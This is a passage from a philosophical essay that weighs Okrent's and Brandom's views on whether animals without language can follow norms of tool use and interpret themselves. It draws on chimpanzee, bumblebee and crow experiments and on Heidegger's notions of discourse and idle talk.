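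He also says in a note that, for brevity, he is ignoring the difference between agents that merely have goals and agents that act for reasons. That difference matters at the end of the paper, where he infers that speechless animals have intentional states because they act for reasons in Aristotle's sense. Brandom can accept that speakers must have goals and still reject this inference, because something can be necessary for speech, as breathing is, without being enough for intentional states.

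To show that lions have original intentionality, Okrent has to reject step 3 directly. He needs to show that a lion's desires and perceptions can make crouching reasonable as well as cause it, even though she acknowledges no norm, and that the standard she meets or fails to meet is her own. His account of goals is meant to show both, because a lion that keeps misjudging the wind will starve whatever anyone thinks of her. His case therefore rests mainly on that account, and the regress of rules adds little to it.

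### Brandom's answer

Brandom can first refuse to explain norms in non-normative terms. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* counts the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* among the book's most unsatisfactory parts, but explains that Brandom wants to use the concept of a social norm as a primitive in a theory of meaning. If norms are primitive, it is no objection that he explains one norm by mentioning others. Okrent can hardly complain that this is mysterious in itself, since he too thinks that nobody can explain correctness by starting from bare facts.

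Brandom's best answer, though, concerns what it takes for a state to have content. He says that propositions are what can serve as premises and conclusions, and so can both provide reasons and need them. A parrot can learn to say "red" whenever it sees something red, perhaps as reliably as a person. But it can't conclude that the thing is coloured, or that it isn't green, so Brandom denies that it is claiming anything.

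Suppose a woman tells her companions that the buffalo is upwind. They can ask how she knows, object if she then says it is downwind, and rely on her word when they decide where to hide. Brandom describes this as keeping score of what speakers have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. The standards for her claim come from people who take part in the same practice, which is why he regards its intentionality as original. If a lion crouches when the buffalo is downwind, the lion goes hungry, but neither she nor anyone else holds her to the claim that it was upwind. Brandom can therefore grant that the lion failed to get a meal and say that only we describe the failure as a mistake about the wind.

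This is a serious reply because it doesn't depend on denying that lions have goals. But the lion isn't much like the parrot. Her response to the wind depends on whether there is high grass and whether the buffalo has noticed her, so she combines several pieces of information much as a person combines premises. The chimpanzees that changed their minds when a stone turned up in the box seemed to treat one thing as evidence against another. If content requires only a role in inference, it is reasonable to attribute it to these animals.

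Brandom therefore has to say that content requires the *exchange* of reasons between speakers. Griffin accepts that the practice of giving and asking for reasons is enough to give states content, but he finds no argument in the book that it is necessary. He cites Robert Kirk's 1967 thought experiment about a species of ingenious engineers who neither speak nor live in groups. If one of them built a bridge, watched it sag and added a support, it would be strange to say that the engineer had no reason for adding the support. Brandom could insist that the reason was only in our description, but then he would be assuming his conclusion to reject the example.

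Brandom sometimes suggests a more modest aim. Early in *Making It Explicit*, he says he is investigating "the fanciest sort of intentionality" and wants to give sufficient conditions for a practice to count as linguistic. Okrent could accept this, since he also thinks people have abilities that lions lack. But Griffin thinks this description understates Brandom's position. He notes that Brandom later says the contents of the states involved in practical reasoning presuppose linguistic practices, which rules out practical reasoning in lions altogether.

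According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher Carl Sachs adds a "somatic" intentionality, which belongs to sentient creatures, to the "discursive" intentionality of speakers. A defender of Brandom replies in the same symposium that Brandom's account of observation already assumes that speakers have a wide range of the abilities of sentient animals. If either view counted what sentient animals do as original intentionality, Okrent would have most of what he wants at the second level.

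If Brandom keeps to the stronger view, the band by the stream is a problem for him. Before any of its members can talk, either their shoves are assessments or they aren't. If they are, the members treat washing upstream as incorrect, and this attitude seems to be about washing upstream. If they aren't, and we merely describe them that way, it is hard to see how the shoves could have established the norms that the first speakers needed. Brandom can reply that language developed gradually, so that no generation was the first to speak, just as no Latin-speaking parents raised the first child to speak French. But the change from Latin to French began with people who already had a language, so he still has to explain how the band's behaviour, if it was about nothing, could set standards for what speakers mean.

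## Using tools as a community prescribes

Okrent uses the example of a hammer serving as a paperweight to show that a person can use a tool successfully without using it as one ought to. Someone who puts a hammer on a pile of letters near an open window to keep them in place gets what she wants, but she isn't using the hammer as a hammer.

Two norms apply to tools. Under the instrumental norm, an action is right if it serves the agent's ends. Using a hammer as a paperweight could then be a mistake only if it got in the way of something else the agent wanted, such as hanging a picture. Under the prescriptive norm, an action is right if it fits what the agent's community treats as the correct way to use that kind of tool, whatever the agent wants. An action can meet either norm and fail the other. A man may swing a badly made hammer exactly as his teacher showed him and only bend the nails.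 A woman with an unusual grip may drive nails faster than anyone else in her village, even though her neighbours tell her she is holding the hammer wrong.

Okrent says that someone who uses a hammer as a paperweight fails to use it as she should. This seems too strong if the prescriptive norm depends on what other members of the community would correct, since hardly anyone would object to using a hammer this way. It is more accurate to say that the norm for hammers governs hammering, and that she is doing something else. She would break the norm if she held the hammer by its head to drive in a nail. But Okrent's main point still holds, because nobody could work out what a hammer is by listing everything it is good for.

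### Finding, copying and correcting

A chimpanzee that picks up a stone and cracks a nut with it is using a found object, as Okrent thinks many instrumentally rational animals do. If a second chimpanzee watches and then cracks nuts too, it has copied that use. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* distinguishes two ways of doing this. In emulation, the learner aims at the same result without copying the technique, while in imitation it copies the technique. Imitation can give a group a shared way of doing something that members could do in other ways. But a perfect imitator may copy only because copying gets it nuts, and then it still follows only the instrumental norm.

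Treating a use as correct is a further step, and three kinds of behaviour would be evidence for it. Group members would correct a chimpanzee that used the stone differently, for example by shoving the chimpanzee or welcoming it only when it did things their way. The chimpanzee would change its technique in response, and it would later correct others. The same responses made washing downstream a norm in the speechless band.

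The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggests a similar test in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*. If newcomers to a group of vervet monkeys adopted the group's taste in food *because* the residents rewarded the usual way of feeding or punished other ways, Heyes would count this as normative. She calls the newcomers' part "compliance" and the residents' part "enforcement", and holds that together they are enough for implicit norms. Explicit norms also need commentary, or judging in words what is appropriate, which Monsó and Moore (2023) describe in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*.

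A good test would also separate the two norms. The unusual technique should work as well as the usual one and leave the onlookers no worse off. Otherwise, they might shove a chimpanzee just because it had spilled their food.

### Two ways into the Pan-pipes

In *Conformity to cultural norms of tool use in chimpanzees*, Whiten, Horner and de Waal (2005) built an apparatus, the "Pan-pipes", that chimpanzees could get food from in two ways. It stood just outside the cage, with food trapped behind a blockage in the upper of two pipes. A chimpanzee could poke a stick under a flap and push the blockage back, or slip the stick under some hooks and lift it. Either way, the food rolled down to the chimpanzee.

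The researchers trained a high-ranking female from each of two captive groups, one to poke and the other to lift, out of sight of the rest. Each female's 16 companions then watched her for 20 minutes a day over seven days, before the whole group got access to the pipes for a total of 36 hours. In each group, 15 of the 16 companions got food. Six chimpanzees in a third group, who had no expert to watch, had an hour each with the pipes and four and a half hours together, and none of them got food.

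Most chimpanzees adopted the method they had watched. Among each animal's first successes, up to a limit of 30, the median share achieved by lifting was 73.3 per cent in the group with the lifting expert and zero in the poking group. Two months later, 23 chimpanzees worked at the pipes again, and the difference had grown. All but one in the poking group now only poked, and all but two in the lifting group lifted.

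Fourteen chimpanzees discovered both methods. The researchers could compare 13 of them across the two months, and the median share of their own group's method rose from 75 to 99.4 per cent. For eight of them this meant lifting more, although poking seemed to come more easily to chimpanzees. Whiten and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees were conforming to a group norm, and suggest that social bonds motivated this rather than food.

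A less social explanation is that the chimpanzees were settling into habits. An animal that already lifts three times out of four may end up always lifting, even if it pays no further attention to its companions, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing its lever. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in bees, which kept preferring the method they had seen a trained bee use even after discovering another. If a lasting preference of this kind is enough for following a norm, then bumblebees also follow norms.

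The word "conformity" also has several meanings. According to *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*, an animal may simply copy the majority, or it may give up an existing preference to match the others. It may even have a conformist bias, meaning it is more likely to choose the common option than that option's frequency would predict. If 70 per cent of a group lifts, a learner that copies a random companion has a 70 per cent chance of lifting, while a learner with a conformist bias has a higher chance. According to the paper, no known studies test for this bias in apes. The Pan-pipes experiment may show chimpanzees giving up a preference. This fits with a later result from Watson, Lambeth and colleagues (2018), who found in *Chimpanzees prioritise social information over pre-existing behaviours in a group context* that chimpanzees in groups put what they learned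 from others ahead of what they already did, but chimpanzees in pairs did not.

Some critics doubt that the chimpanzees were copying a technique. According to a report by BioEd Online, they may have learned how the pipes worked by watching the pipes rather than the expert. Other critics point out that in experiments of this design, chimpanzees without an expert typically invent both methods. The six animals in the third group didn't, but testing six chimpanzees for a few hours each provides only weak evidence of what chimpanzees can't invent.

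The experiment therefore shows that a use can spread through a group and last, and perhaps that chimpanzees prefer the common use. It doesn't show that they treat that use as correct. Two chimpanzees went against their group. One only poked, and the other poked more and more while its companions lifted. Whiten and colleagues don't describe any chimpanzee objecting. The Pan-pipes would be a good place to look for objections, since both methods produce the same food and neither harms the onlookers.

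### Skills that no animal found alone

Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they don't invent by themselves.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, drop the ball into a hole in the drawer and let the drawer slide back. The box stood in each group's enclosure for three months with about 75 balls lying around it, and nobody solved it. It stayed for another eight months under looser supervision, and the keepers never found a ball inside.

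The researchers then trained one female in each group, which took eight daily sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill. Rachel learned after watching only nine successes from close by, while another chimpanzee, Renate, watched 406 and never learned.

To find out whether watching made the difference, the researchers compared the order in which the chimpanzees learned with the record of who had watched whom. In their model, a chimpanzee that has watched *n* successes learns at a rate of

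*b*(1 + *sn*)

where *b* is the rate at which a similar chimpanzee would learn without watching anyone, and *s* measures how much each observation helps. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for *s* starts at 0.461 and has no upper limit. At the lowest value, a chimpanzee that has watched ten successes learns 1 + 10 × 0.461 = 5.61 times as fast as one that has watched none.

This estimate matters because conditions changed between the two parts of the experiment. In the second part, the box was attached to the mesh of the indoor building, and a person handed out the peanuts. These changes might have made the task easier for all the chimpanzees, but they don't explain why those that had watched more tended to learn sooner. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think the chimpanzees learned how to do the task by watching, but they leave it to further studies to rule out that the animals learned only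 where to act and on what. Chimpanzees also don't learn everything that people show them. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that demonstrations failed, possibly because the animals had little interest in the task.

In the other experiment, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bees a box with two tabs. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one. Pushing the red tab turned the lid and uncovered sugar water. Three colonies had closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. Even the bees trained as demonstrators wouldn't push the blue tab until the researchers added a reward for doing so, which they later removed.

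Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator for up to 13.3 hours each, and five of them learned to open the box. They had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab. All five had followed demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned anything. (The numbers are small. If the technique made no difference, all five learners would still have had squeezing demonstrators about one time in twelve.)

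Bridges and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. A bee that walks close behind a squeezing demonstrator ends up squeezing too, and then finds sugar. It repeats the technique without having to imitate what it saw, and the movement is short enough for the bee to associate all of it with the reward.

Both experiments are about copying a use, and the bees may have done even that indirectly. Neither tests whether animals treat a use as correct, since each task had only one solution that worked. An animal that did something different got nothing, so the instrumental norm was enough to make all the animals use the same solution. A group can pass on a skill that nobody could invent alone if its members have good ways of learning, but this doesn't require them to have a norm about it. Having a norm requires a certain response to those who depart from it. A group could have an elaborate norm about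 something easy, such as which hand to eat with.

### What happens to the odd one out

Wild chimpanzees come closer to having a reason other than food to conform. Females often leave the group they were born in and join another. *Cultural variation between neighbouring communities of chimpanzees at Gombe, Tanzania* describes reports that immigrant females adopt their new community's way of cracking nuts within weeks, even when it gets them less food. An animal guided only by how well a method gets nuts should keep its old one. But the newcomer may have other aims, such as staying close to the others, and copying could serve those aims without anyone enforcing the new method.

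Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, list a case that hints at enforcement, though it doesn't involve tools. Females in one community habitually walk with their arms crossed, and an immigrant that adopted this walk was better integrated than one that didn't. If the residents welcomed her because of how she walked, they were rewarding her for conforming. But she may have copied the residents because she already spent more time with them, and a comparison of two animals can't show which came first.

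Research on punishment shows that animals respond to one another's behaviour, but so far it provides little evidence about correct use. In the one experimental test that *The emergence of human prosociality* reports, dominant chimpanzees who watched one chimpanzee take another's food didn't punish the thief, even when they outranked it and the victim was a relative. When a thief took their own food, they collapsed the table it was on. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* reports that in the largest observational study of third-party punishment in chimpanzees, outsiders intervened in only 14 of 175 cases. Correcting a use as a use requires objecting even when the loss is someone else's, because someone who objects only to her own losses may just be defending her interests.

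Punishing on behalf of others may not require much of a mind either. *In search of animal normativity* (Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) mentions reports of it in chimpanzees and vervet monkeys, but also in cleaner fish. Pairs of these fish eat parasites off a larger fish. If the female bites off some of its mucus instead, the male chases her.

The newest fieldwork is still about how traditions differ. In *Variation in cultural attitude, knowledge and individual motivational factors impact engagement*, Mannion, Ndora and colleagues (2026) gave three chimpanzee communities in Uganda an apparatus that mimics a beehive, and asked how much the differences in their approach to it were due to the community and how much to the individual. That could show how a community uses tools, but not how its members treat someone who uses a tool differently.

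### Andrews and Westra against Tomasello

Whether any of this amounts to a norm depends partly on what a norm is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) observes that the debate depends as much on conceptual issues as on facts about particular species.

Kristin Andrews and Evan Westra, with several colleagues, want to postpone the question about minds. They define a "normative regularity" as a pattern of similar behaviour in a community that its members maintain by social means, such as punishment, acceptance or higher status. People drinking more water on a hot day doesn't qualify, because the heat explains it. They compare their approach with research on animal culture, which had stalled in the 1990s because sceptics insisted that culture required teaching and imitation. Once researchers agreed on ways to identify traditions by behaviour, they found them in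 species from chimpanzees to fruit flies, and could then ask what sort of learning produced each one.

This is a more cautious position than the claim that animals have norms. Andrews and colleagues call the present evidence for such norms only suggestive. They say information is generally lacking on what happens to animals that deviate, and they think future research should look into this.

Tomasello, in contrast, ties norms to shared intentionality, a capacity to form intentions together with others and to understand oneself as part of a "we". On this view, as Westra and colleagues summarise it, children first understand each partner's role in a joint task, and later what "we", as a group, demand of one another. *The emergence of human prosociality* similarly holds that a norm must be binding and apply to whoever is in the relevant position, including the strongest member of the group.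 It accepts that subordinate primates follow a rule against taking food from dominants, but attributes this to learning and fear of retaliation.

The two sides could agree on what every chimpanzee does and still disagree about norms. The behavioural definition seems too wide for Okrent's purposes. Andrews and colleagues accept that it may include Mormon crickets, which march in huge swarms looking for nutrients and eat any cricket that falls out of line. This keeps the crickets marching, but a cricket that eats its neighbour may be after a meal, and the eaten cricket can't correct its behaviour. Andrews and colleagues include such cases on purpose, so that they can ask later which kinds of mind maintain which regularities. They then distinguish between patterns that simply emerge from biology and cases where an animal represents a standard, perhaps by feeling that something is off. Social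 tool use would have to be of the second kind.

Tomasello's definition may be too narrow for Okrent, and it could also undermine his ordering of the levels. If treating a use as correct requires understanding oneself as one of "us", social tool use already includes a kind of self-understanding. It is then hard to see how a group could have prescribed tools without any self-interpretation, which Okrent puts one level higher. He could answer that a member who shoves someone for using a tool oddly need only care how that person uses it, without any view about who she herself is. This is plausible for a single shove, but it is less clear that she could accept shoves from others for breaking the same standard without some sense that it applies to her too. She might, however, have that sense without grasping the role that makes her who she is, which is what Okrent means by self-interpretation.

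Andrews and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Birch that would fit Okrent's view better. Birch thinks human norms grew out of the skilled control our ancestors needed to make standardised tools. A toolmaker has to sense when a strike has gone wrong before the tool is finished, and this sense could later have extended to other people's work and to other practices. If so, a sense of correct use could have come from individual skill, without needing a "we" at the start. Andrews and Westra think the kind of representation Birch has in mind is probably widespread among animals.

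### Enforcement among insects

If Okrent is right about dependence, a group can prescribe how tools are used only if its members act for reasons. The leafcutter ants imagined earlier, which bit any nestmate that handled leaves in an unusual way, are a possible counterexample. Real insects do something similar, though not with tools. In several species of bee, wasp and ant, workers normally leave reproduction to the queen, and nestmates police those that lay eggs.

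This policing does not provide all three kinds of evidence. Nestmates do act against the offender. But if workers lay fewer eggs because natural selection has favoured those that don't waste effort on eggs that others will destroy, no individual has changed her behaviour in response to correction.

Suppose the ants also learned from bites, so that an ant bitten for handling leaves in a certain way became less likely to do it again and began biting others that did. They would then meet all three conditions, yet they could be purely Skinnerian creatures, learning from results without foreseeing any. Heyes would apparently have to accept that they have implicit norms, because she doesn't require enforcers to intend to change anyone's behaviour. If she is right, and these norms are enough for social tool use, the third level can exist without the second.

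Okrent needs a reason to exclude such ants that isn't just a decision about words, and his account of the lion suggests one. Her desire was a desire for the buffalo because she could pursue the same goal by different means. If an ant bites whenever it detects a certain smell, its behaviour doesn't determine whether it objects to how its nestmate handles the leaf or only to the smell. An animal that blocked the offender when biting failed, recognised the same misuse in an unfamiliar form, and stopped once the offender used the leaf properly would give much better evidence that it objected to the misuse. But that animal would be pursuing an end flexibly, which is instrumental rationality. So arguably only animals that act for reasons can treat a *use* as incorrect, rather than react to a sign of misuse.

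The argument is stronger for those who correct others than for those who only comply, since an ant could learn from bites without knowing what they were for. It also doesn't rule out insects. In earlier experiments that Bridges and colleagues describe, bumblebees learned to roll balls for a reward by watching a demonstrator, and improved on what the demonstrator did. This seems to show some flexibility about means, so an insect species that enforced the use of a tool might have both abilities, in which case it wouldn't be a counterexample.

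## Self-interpretation without speech

Okrent's fourth level begins when someone stops hammering to mend or improve the hammer itself, which Heidegger calls interpretation. Members of a group can correct one another's hammering without ever doing this. Okrent holds that anyone who can interpret a tool in this way can also interpret herself. Brandom denies that a creature without language could, strictly speaking, interpret a tool.

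### Brandom's argument from idle talk

Brandom's main argument has four steps:

1. Nothing is Dasein unless it has discourse.
2. Nothing has discourse unless it sometimes engages in idle talk.
3. Nothing engages in idle talk unless it has language.
4. Nothing has language unless it can make assertions.

It follows that nothing is Dasein unless it can make assertions.

The first step would settle the matter if Heidegger used *Rede*, the German word for discourse, in its normal sense of talk. He uses it more broadly, for the "articulation of intelligibility", which is roughly marking out how things make sense together. A group that treats hammers as being for nails, and nails as being for boards, seems to do some of this without words. Haugeland took the basic form of discourse to be telling right from wrong in what people do, and someone can express that with a shove. Everyone in the dispute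 accepts that Dasein needs discourse in Heidegger's sense, so Brandom has to show that discourse requires language.

Idle talk (*Gerede*) is gossip in a wide sense. People accept something because others say it, and they pass it on without checking. Heidegger doesn't mean the term as an insult. Everyone grows up with a stock of received views and has to start from these even to question them. Brandom concludes, and Okrent agrees, that a group with discourse must have some idle talk, though much of its discourse may be better grounded.

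The third step is the one they dispute. Suppose Anna tells Ben that the bridge is shut, and Ben tells Carla. Ben's only ground is that Anna said so. Carla could repeat the claim on the same ground, or she could notice that buses are still arriving from across the river and conclude that the bridge is open. On Brandom's account, one becomes entitled to a claim in one of these two ways, either by taking it over from someone else or by inferring it from other claims one is prepared to defend. The first way depends on the second. If everyone who said the bridge was shut had only heard it from someone else, nobody would be entitled to say it. So idle talk relies on a contrast between what people say and what the talk is about, even though the people engaged in it ignore the contrast.

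Brandom thinks that only language supplies this contrast. He recognises a single standard for using hammers, which is what people do with them: "if one uses hammers as others do, then one uses them correctly". On this view, a whole town can't be wrong about how to use a hammer, though it can be wrong about the bridge. In a 1983 article, Brandom had already described a world of equipment as one about which there are no facts beyond how all the Dasein involved take things to be.

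Brandom has other arguments for the same conclusion. Heidegger lists the ways people deal with one another in discourse, such as agreeing, refusing, demanding and warning, and all of them involve speech. Brandom admits that this suggests his conclusion but doesn't prove it. He also argues from two relatives of idle talk. One is curiosity, the wish to see new things just to have seen them. On his reading of Heidegger, this detached looking ends in assertions. The other is what Heidegger calls ambiguity, the habit of endlessly guessing what might happen instead of acting. Such guesses are "what if" thoughts, and Brandom holds that these thoughts get their content from claims that people could assert outright.

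Okrent replies only to the argument from idle talk, which Brandom considers the strongest. This leaves Okrent's defence of his reading of Heidegger incomplete, since Heidegger treats curiosity and ambiguity as belonging to Dasein. This gap matters less for the question about intentionality, because it isn't obvious why a creature that understood itself would also have to be capable of idle speculation.

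### Mending a hammer

Suppose nobody in a village can speak, and the villagers' hammer heads often fly off. The villagers push them back on and keep working. One day, a woman drives a small wedge into the top of her hammer's handle, which spreads the wood and holds the head tight. Her neighbours have never seen this done, so they pull the wedge out, and she puts it back.

Okrent thinks she may be right and everyone else wrong. She would be wrong if using a hammer correctly were only a matter of using it as others do. But hammers are for driving nails, and whether a wedge helps with this doesn't depend on what anyone in the village does or accepts. When she puts the wedge back, she is relying on what the hammer is for, against what her neighbours have taught her. So without saying anything, she has both sides of the contrast that Brandom reserves for speakers.

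Okrent accepts that discourse requires idle talk, so he also needs a wordless version of it. He finds one in how people mend things in front of others. An onlooker can see how the woman takes the hammer without being able to examine the hammer herself. Other villagers may later start driving wedges into their own hammer handles because she does, even if the heads were never loose. They have adopted her view of hammers on her authority alone, just as Ben adopted Anna's view of the bridge.

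Okrent can hold that a community's practice determines what a hammer is and still allow someone to appeal to what a hammer is when disagreeing with the community. The practice can settle what hammers are for without settling what serves that purpose. A town council can decide that a wall is there to keep out floods, and then build it too low. Likewise, the villagers' practice makes hammers tools for driving nails, but it can't make a hammer with a loose head good for driving them.

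This seems enough to show that Brandom's premise about hammers is false as he states it. The premise also fits badly with some of what Heidegger wrote. McKinney points out in *Objectivity and Reflection in Heidegger's Theory of Intentionality* that Heidegger doesn't regard a hammer's function as merely a way of taking the hammer. For Heidegger, someone who uses a hammer well finds it as it already is.

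Okrent concedes, though, that Brandom's premise is probably true of animals that never repair or improve their tools, which narrows what his reply can prove. This is surprising, because he has just argued that all tool use has to be generally successful as well as socially correct. If so, two standards apply even to animals at his third level, which he says don't improve their tools. He presumably means that an animal must not only be subject to both standards but also be able to follow one against the other, as the woman does when she puts the wedge back.

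Brandom could answer that the woman still hasn't done what Carla did. Carla reasoned from the buses to the bridge, and she could have used what she knew about the bridge in reasoning about countless other things, whereas the woman has only found something that works. Yet the woman might go on to wedge her axe, or leave alone a hammer whose head is already tight, and then her discovery about one hammer would guide what she does with other tools. She might even hammer hard in front of her neighbours to show them that the head stays on, which looks rather like giving them a reason. Brandom can insist that she isn't really giving one, but he can no longer support this by saying that hammers have just one standard.

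### Crows and chimpanzees that make tools

The reply may prove too much, because some animals make and mend tools. *Design complexity in termite-fishing tools of chimpanzees* (Sanz, Call and Morgan, 2009) describes how wild chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo prepare plant stems for fishing termites out of nests. Before they start fishing, the chimpanzees fray one end of the stem into a brush. The researchers tested frayed and plain stems themselves and found that the frayed ones gathered more termites. When a brush stopped working, the chimpanzees tried to restore it.

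New Caledonian crows make hooks out of twigs. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes a captive crow named Betty who had to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube with only a straight piece of wire. She bent the wire into a hook and pulled the bucket up in nine of ten trials. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz and colleagues, 2016) later reported that crows caught in the wild often bend their sticks too. Betty may therefore have been applying an old habit to a new material, rather than showing the remarkable insight that many people saw in her behavior.

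Heidegger's examples of wordless interpretation include preparing, repairing and improving things. Taken at face value, the list covers what the chimpanzees do. But in *On Layer Cakes*, Okrent describes animals at his second level as using tools they find but not improving them. A crow that trims a twig into a hook has improved the twig in the ordinary sense, and the hook helps the crow reach food it already wants, so improving a tool may take only instrumental rationality.

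If Okrent counted every such improvement as self-interpretation, he would also endanger his claim about dependence. A crow could make a better hook even if no other crow had any view about how to use hooks. It would then have the fourth ability without the third, which his model rules out. So he has to say that the crow improves a stick while the woman in the village improves a *hammer*, and that only she acts in light of a role that her community has established.

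He allows that some animals may meet the stricter standard. In a note to *Heidegger's Pragmatism Redux*, he says there is now much better evidence than in Heidegger's day that some animals can deal with possibilities *as* possibilities, and that if they can, Heidegger would have to count them as Dasein. Planning with a tool one doesn't yet have might be an example. But a crow can represent a hook that doesn't exist yet without representing what hooks are supposed to be for, so such planning would not by itself show that the crow grasps a role.

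### A better tool or a better result

A change to a tool can help its owner get what he wants while making the tool worse at its role. A man who needs firewood might grind the head of his hammer to an edge so that it splits logs, which ruins it as a hammer. If he understands the hammer's role, he can see this as a loss even while he is pleased with the firewood. An animal that cares only about results has no reason to treat the change as damage, unless it expects to need the blunt end again.

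One could look for this difference with an experiment like the one on rats and devalued food. Suppose a group of chimpanzees cracks nuts with wooden-handled hammers. The experimenter feeds one chimpanzee nuts until it no longer wants any, then loosens the head of its hammer in a way the chimpanzee has never seen. If it mends the hammer only when it wants nuts, it is probably treating the repair as a means to nuts. If it mends the hammer even when it doesn't want nuts, habit is an unlikely explanation, because the damage is new.

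Other explanations would remain. The chimpanzee might enjoy fiddling with loose things, so the experimenter should also give it an equally loose object that has no use. It might also mend the hammer because it expects to want nuts tomorrow, which is harder to exclude. It would help to use a hammer that belongs to another chimpanzee and is for a job the mender never does. A chimpanzee that repaired this hammer and left the useless object alone would be responding to what the hammer is for, and not just to what it could get by using it. Even then, it might be doing the owner a favour in the hope of getting one back.

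A chimpanzee that failed the test might still grasp the role. Most carpenters mend their hammers because they want to use them, but they still know what hammers are for. We can tell because we have other evidence about people, much of it from what they say.

The village suggests a different kind of evidence, drawn from the whole group. Suppose some chimpanzees punished a companion for altering a tool, the companion kept altering it, and the others eventually began to punish anyone who used the old version. The group would then have changed its standard because of how well the new tool worked. That would fit Okrent's description closely, since both the group's standard and the tool's purpose would have affected what happened. It would be stronger evidence than any single clever repair, but it would be hard to get, since there is little evidence so far that chimpanzees enforce any standard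 for tools.

Brandom could accept such a finding and repeat that the chimpanzees were doing something very like interpreting. But he would have to explain why it fell short of interpreting. Without the hammer premise, he would have to rely on his broader view that only what can take part in an exchange of reasons has content of its own.

### From the hammer to oneself

Even if the woman in the village grasps what hammers are for, Okrent still has to explain why this makes her a self-interpreter and not just an interpreter of hammers.

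He answers that the purposes of tools lead back to the people who use them. Hammers are for driving nails, which hold boards together, which keep out the weather, all for the sake of some way for people to live. Heidegger calls the last item in this series the "for-the-sake-of-which". On Okrent's reading, it is something one can be, such as a teacher or a parent. In a classroom, the chalk is for writing on the board and the chairs are placed so that pupils can see it, all for the sake of teaching and learning. Writing on the board is part of teaching, whereas a hunt produces a meal as a separate result. So someone who uses chalk as a teacher does is already being a teacher. Okrent thinks that if she can make the chalk's role explicit, she can make her own role explicit too.

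The last part of this doesn't follow as easily as Okrent suggests. A cleaner may know what chalk is for and replace it when it runs out, without thinking of himself as a teacher or wanting to be one. He grasps a role that belongs to somebody, but to interpret himself he also has to see some role as his own. Okrent could answer that the cleaner does this when he looks after his own mops and buckets. But then the cleaner's relation to the role must be what makes him a self-interpreter, and mending the tool is only a sign of that relation.

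*Beyond the Tools of the Trade* (Magid, 2015) raises the further difficulty that being a gardener may explain how a spade makes sense to someone, but not how a toothbrush does. A father in Los Angeles who goes out to buy food for his children deals with car keys and exit ramps, while a father in New York deals with pavements and turnstiles. They have the same role, so the role can't explain why different things make sense to each of them. Magid instead appeals to cultural identity, which people don't choose. If he is right, the woman who mends a hammer may show an understanding of herself as a carpenter, but someone who mends a broken step might show only that she belongs to a place where people live in houses with steps.

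This could help Okrent in one way, because members of a speechless group could understand themselves simply as belonging to it, even if they had no different trades. But the evidence on chimpanzees doesn't show that they understand themselves this way. A female that moves to a new community and adopts its way of cracking nuts may have learned what is done there without thinking of herself as one of them.

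It would also make another part of Okrent's account harder to satisfy. Okrent says that who one is must be an open question for Dasein, and that every Dasein knows this at some level, if only because it is sometimes tempted to live differently. A worker honeybee moves from nursing larvae to foraging as she ages, but there is no reason to think she is ever tempted to go back. In a village where everyone does the same work in the same way, a woman could mend hammers all her life and never face the possibility of being anything else. She would grasp the role of her tools, and perhaps her own role, but her role might not be an issue for her.

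Heidegger also requires that Dasein relate to its own death, the possibility of not being at all, and he holds that this relation allows it to take anything as something that exists. Okrent points out that the argument moves between two senses of not being: ceasing to be something, as when someone gives up philosophy, and dying. An animal could be torn between two ways of living without any idea of death, so even if it had an open question about how to live, it might still not be Dasein in Heidegger's full sense.

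It would be clearer to separate two abilities that Okrent puts in one level: grasping what one's tools are for and treating one's own role as an open question. The wedge is a good argument that the first doesn't require language, but a weak one that the second doesn't.

### Other ways of interpreting oneself

McKinney rejects the idea that self-understanding consists in commitment to a social role. He objects that being a shoemaker or a professor is itself something a person cares about, so it can't explain what it is to care about anything, which is what Heidegger wanted to explain. He proposes that people aim, in everything they do, to maintain their ability to make sense of their surroundings. He calls this self-maintenance, in contrast with self-definition.

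On this view, the woman with the wedge is maintaining her grip on a world in which hammers work, and she doesn't have to see herself as a carpenter to do so. This connects the tool to the self more directly than Okrent's account does, but it also weakens the connection with social roles that Okrent needs. A solitary animal that explored and restored order to its surroundings might be maintaining its grip on them too. McKinney means a more demanding capacity, which involves holding oneself responsible to norms. It is still an open question whether an animal could do that without speech.

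Haugeland came to think that a person's relation to her way of life mattered more than her conformity to it. His early account described creatures that imitate and censure one another, and Brandom objected that the same account could fit creatures without language. According to Kraatz's *Haugeland*, a review of Haugeland's collected papers on Heidegger, he later called it "a grievous mistake" to have treated social norms as the essence of Dasein. Those norms describe only the everyday way of living, in which people do what one does. *Beholdenness to entities and the concept of Dasein* connects his later reading with a worry about being trapped in one's own understanding, with no way to check it against things themselves.

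In the later account, Dasein is a way of life that a community shares, as it might share a language, and an individual can take responsibility for whether that way of life is tenable. For example, an astronomer whose observations keep contradicting her theory can't ignore them, because her practice requires her to get the planets right. She checks her instruments and calculations, and if nothing helps, she may have to give up the theory and perhaps even the way of doing astronomy that she was trained in. The woman who puts back the wedge also refuses to accept a practice that fails by its own standard, but on a smaller scale, since she gives up one habit and her way of life goes on as before.

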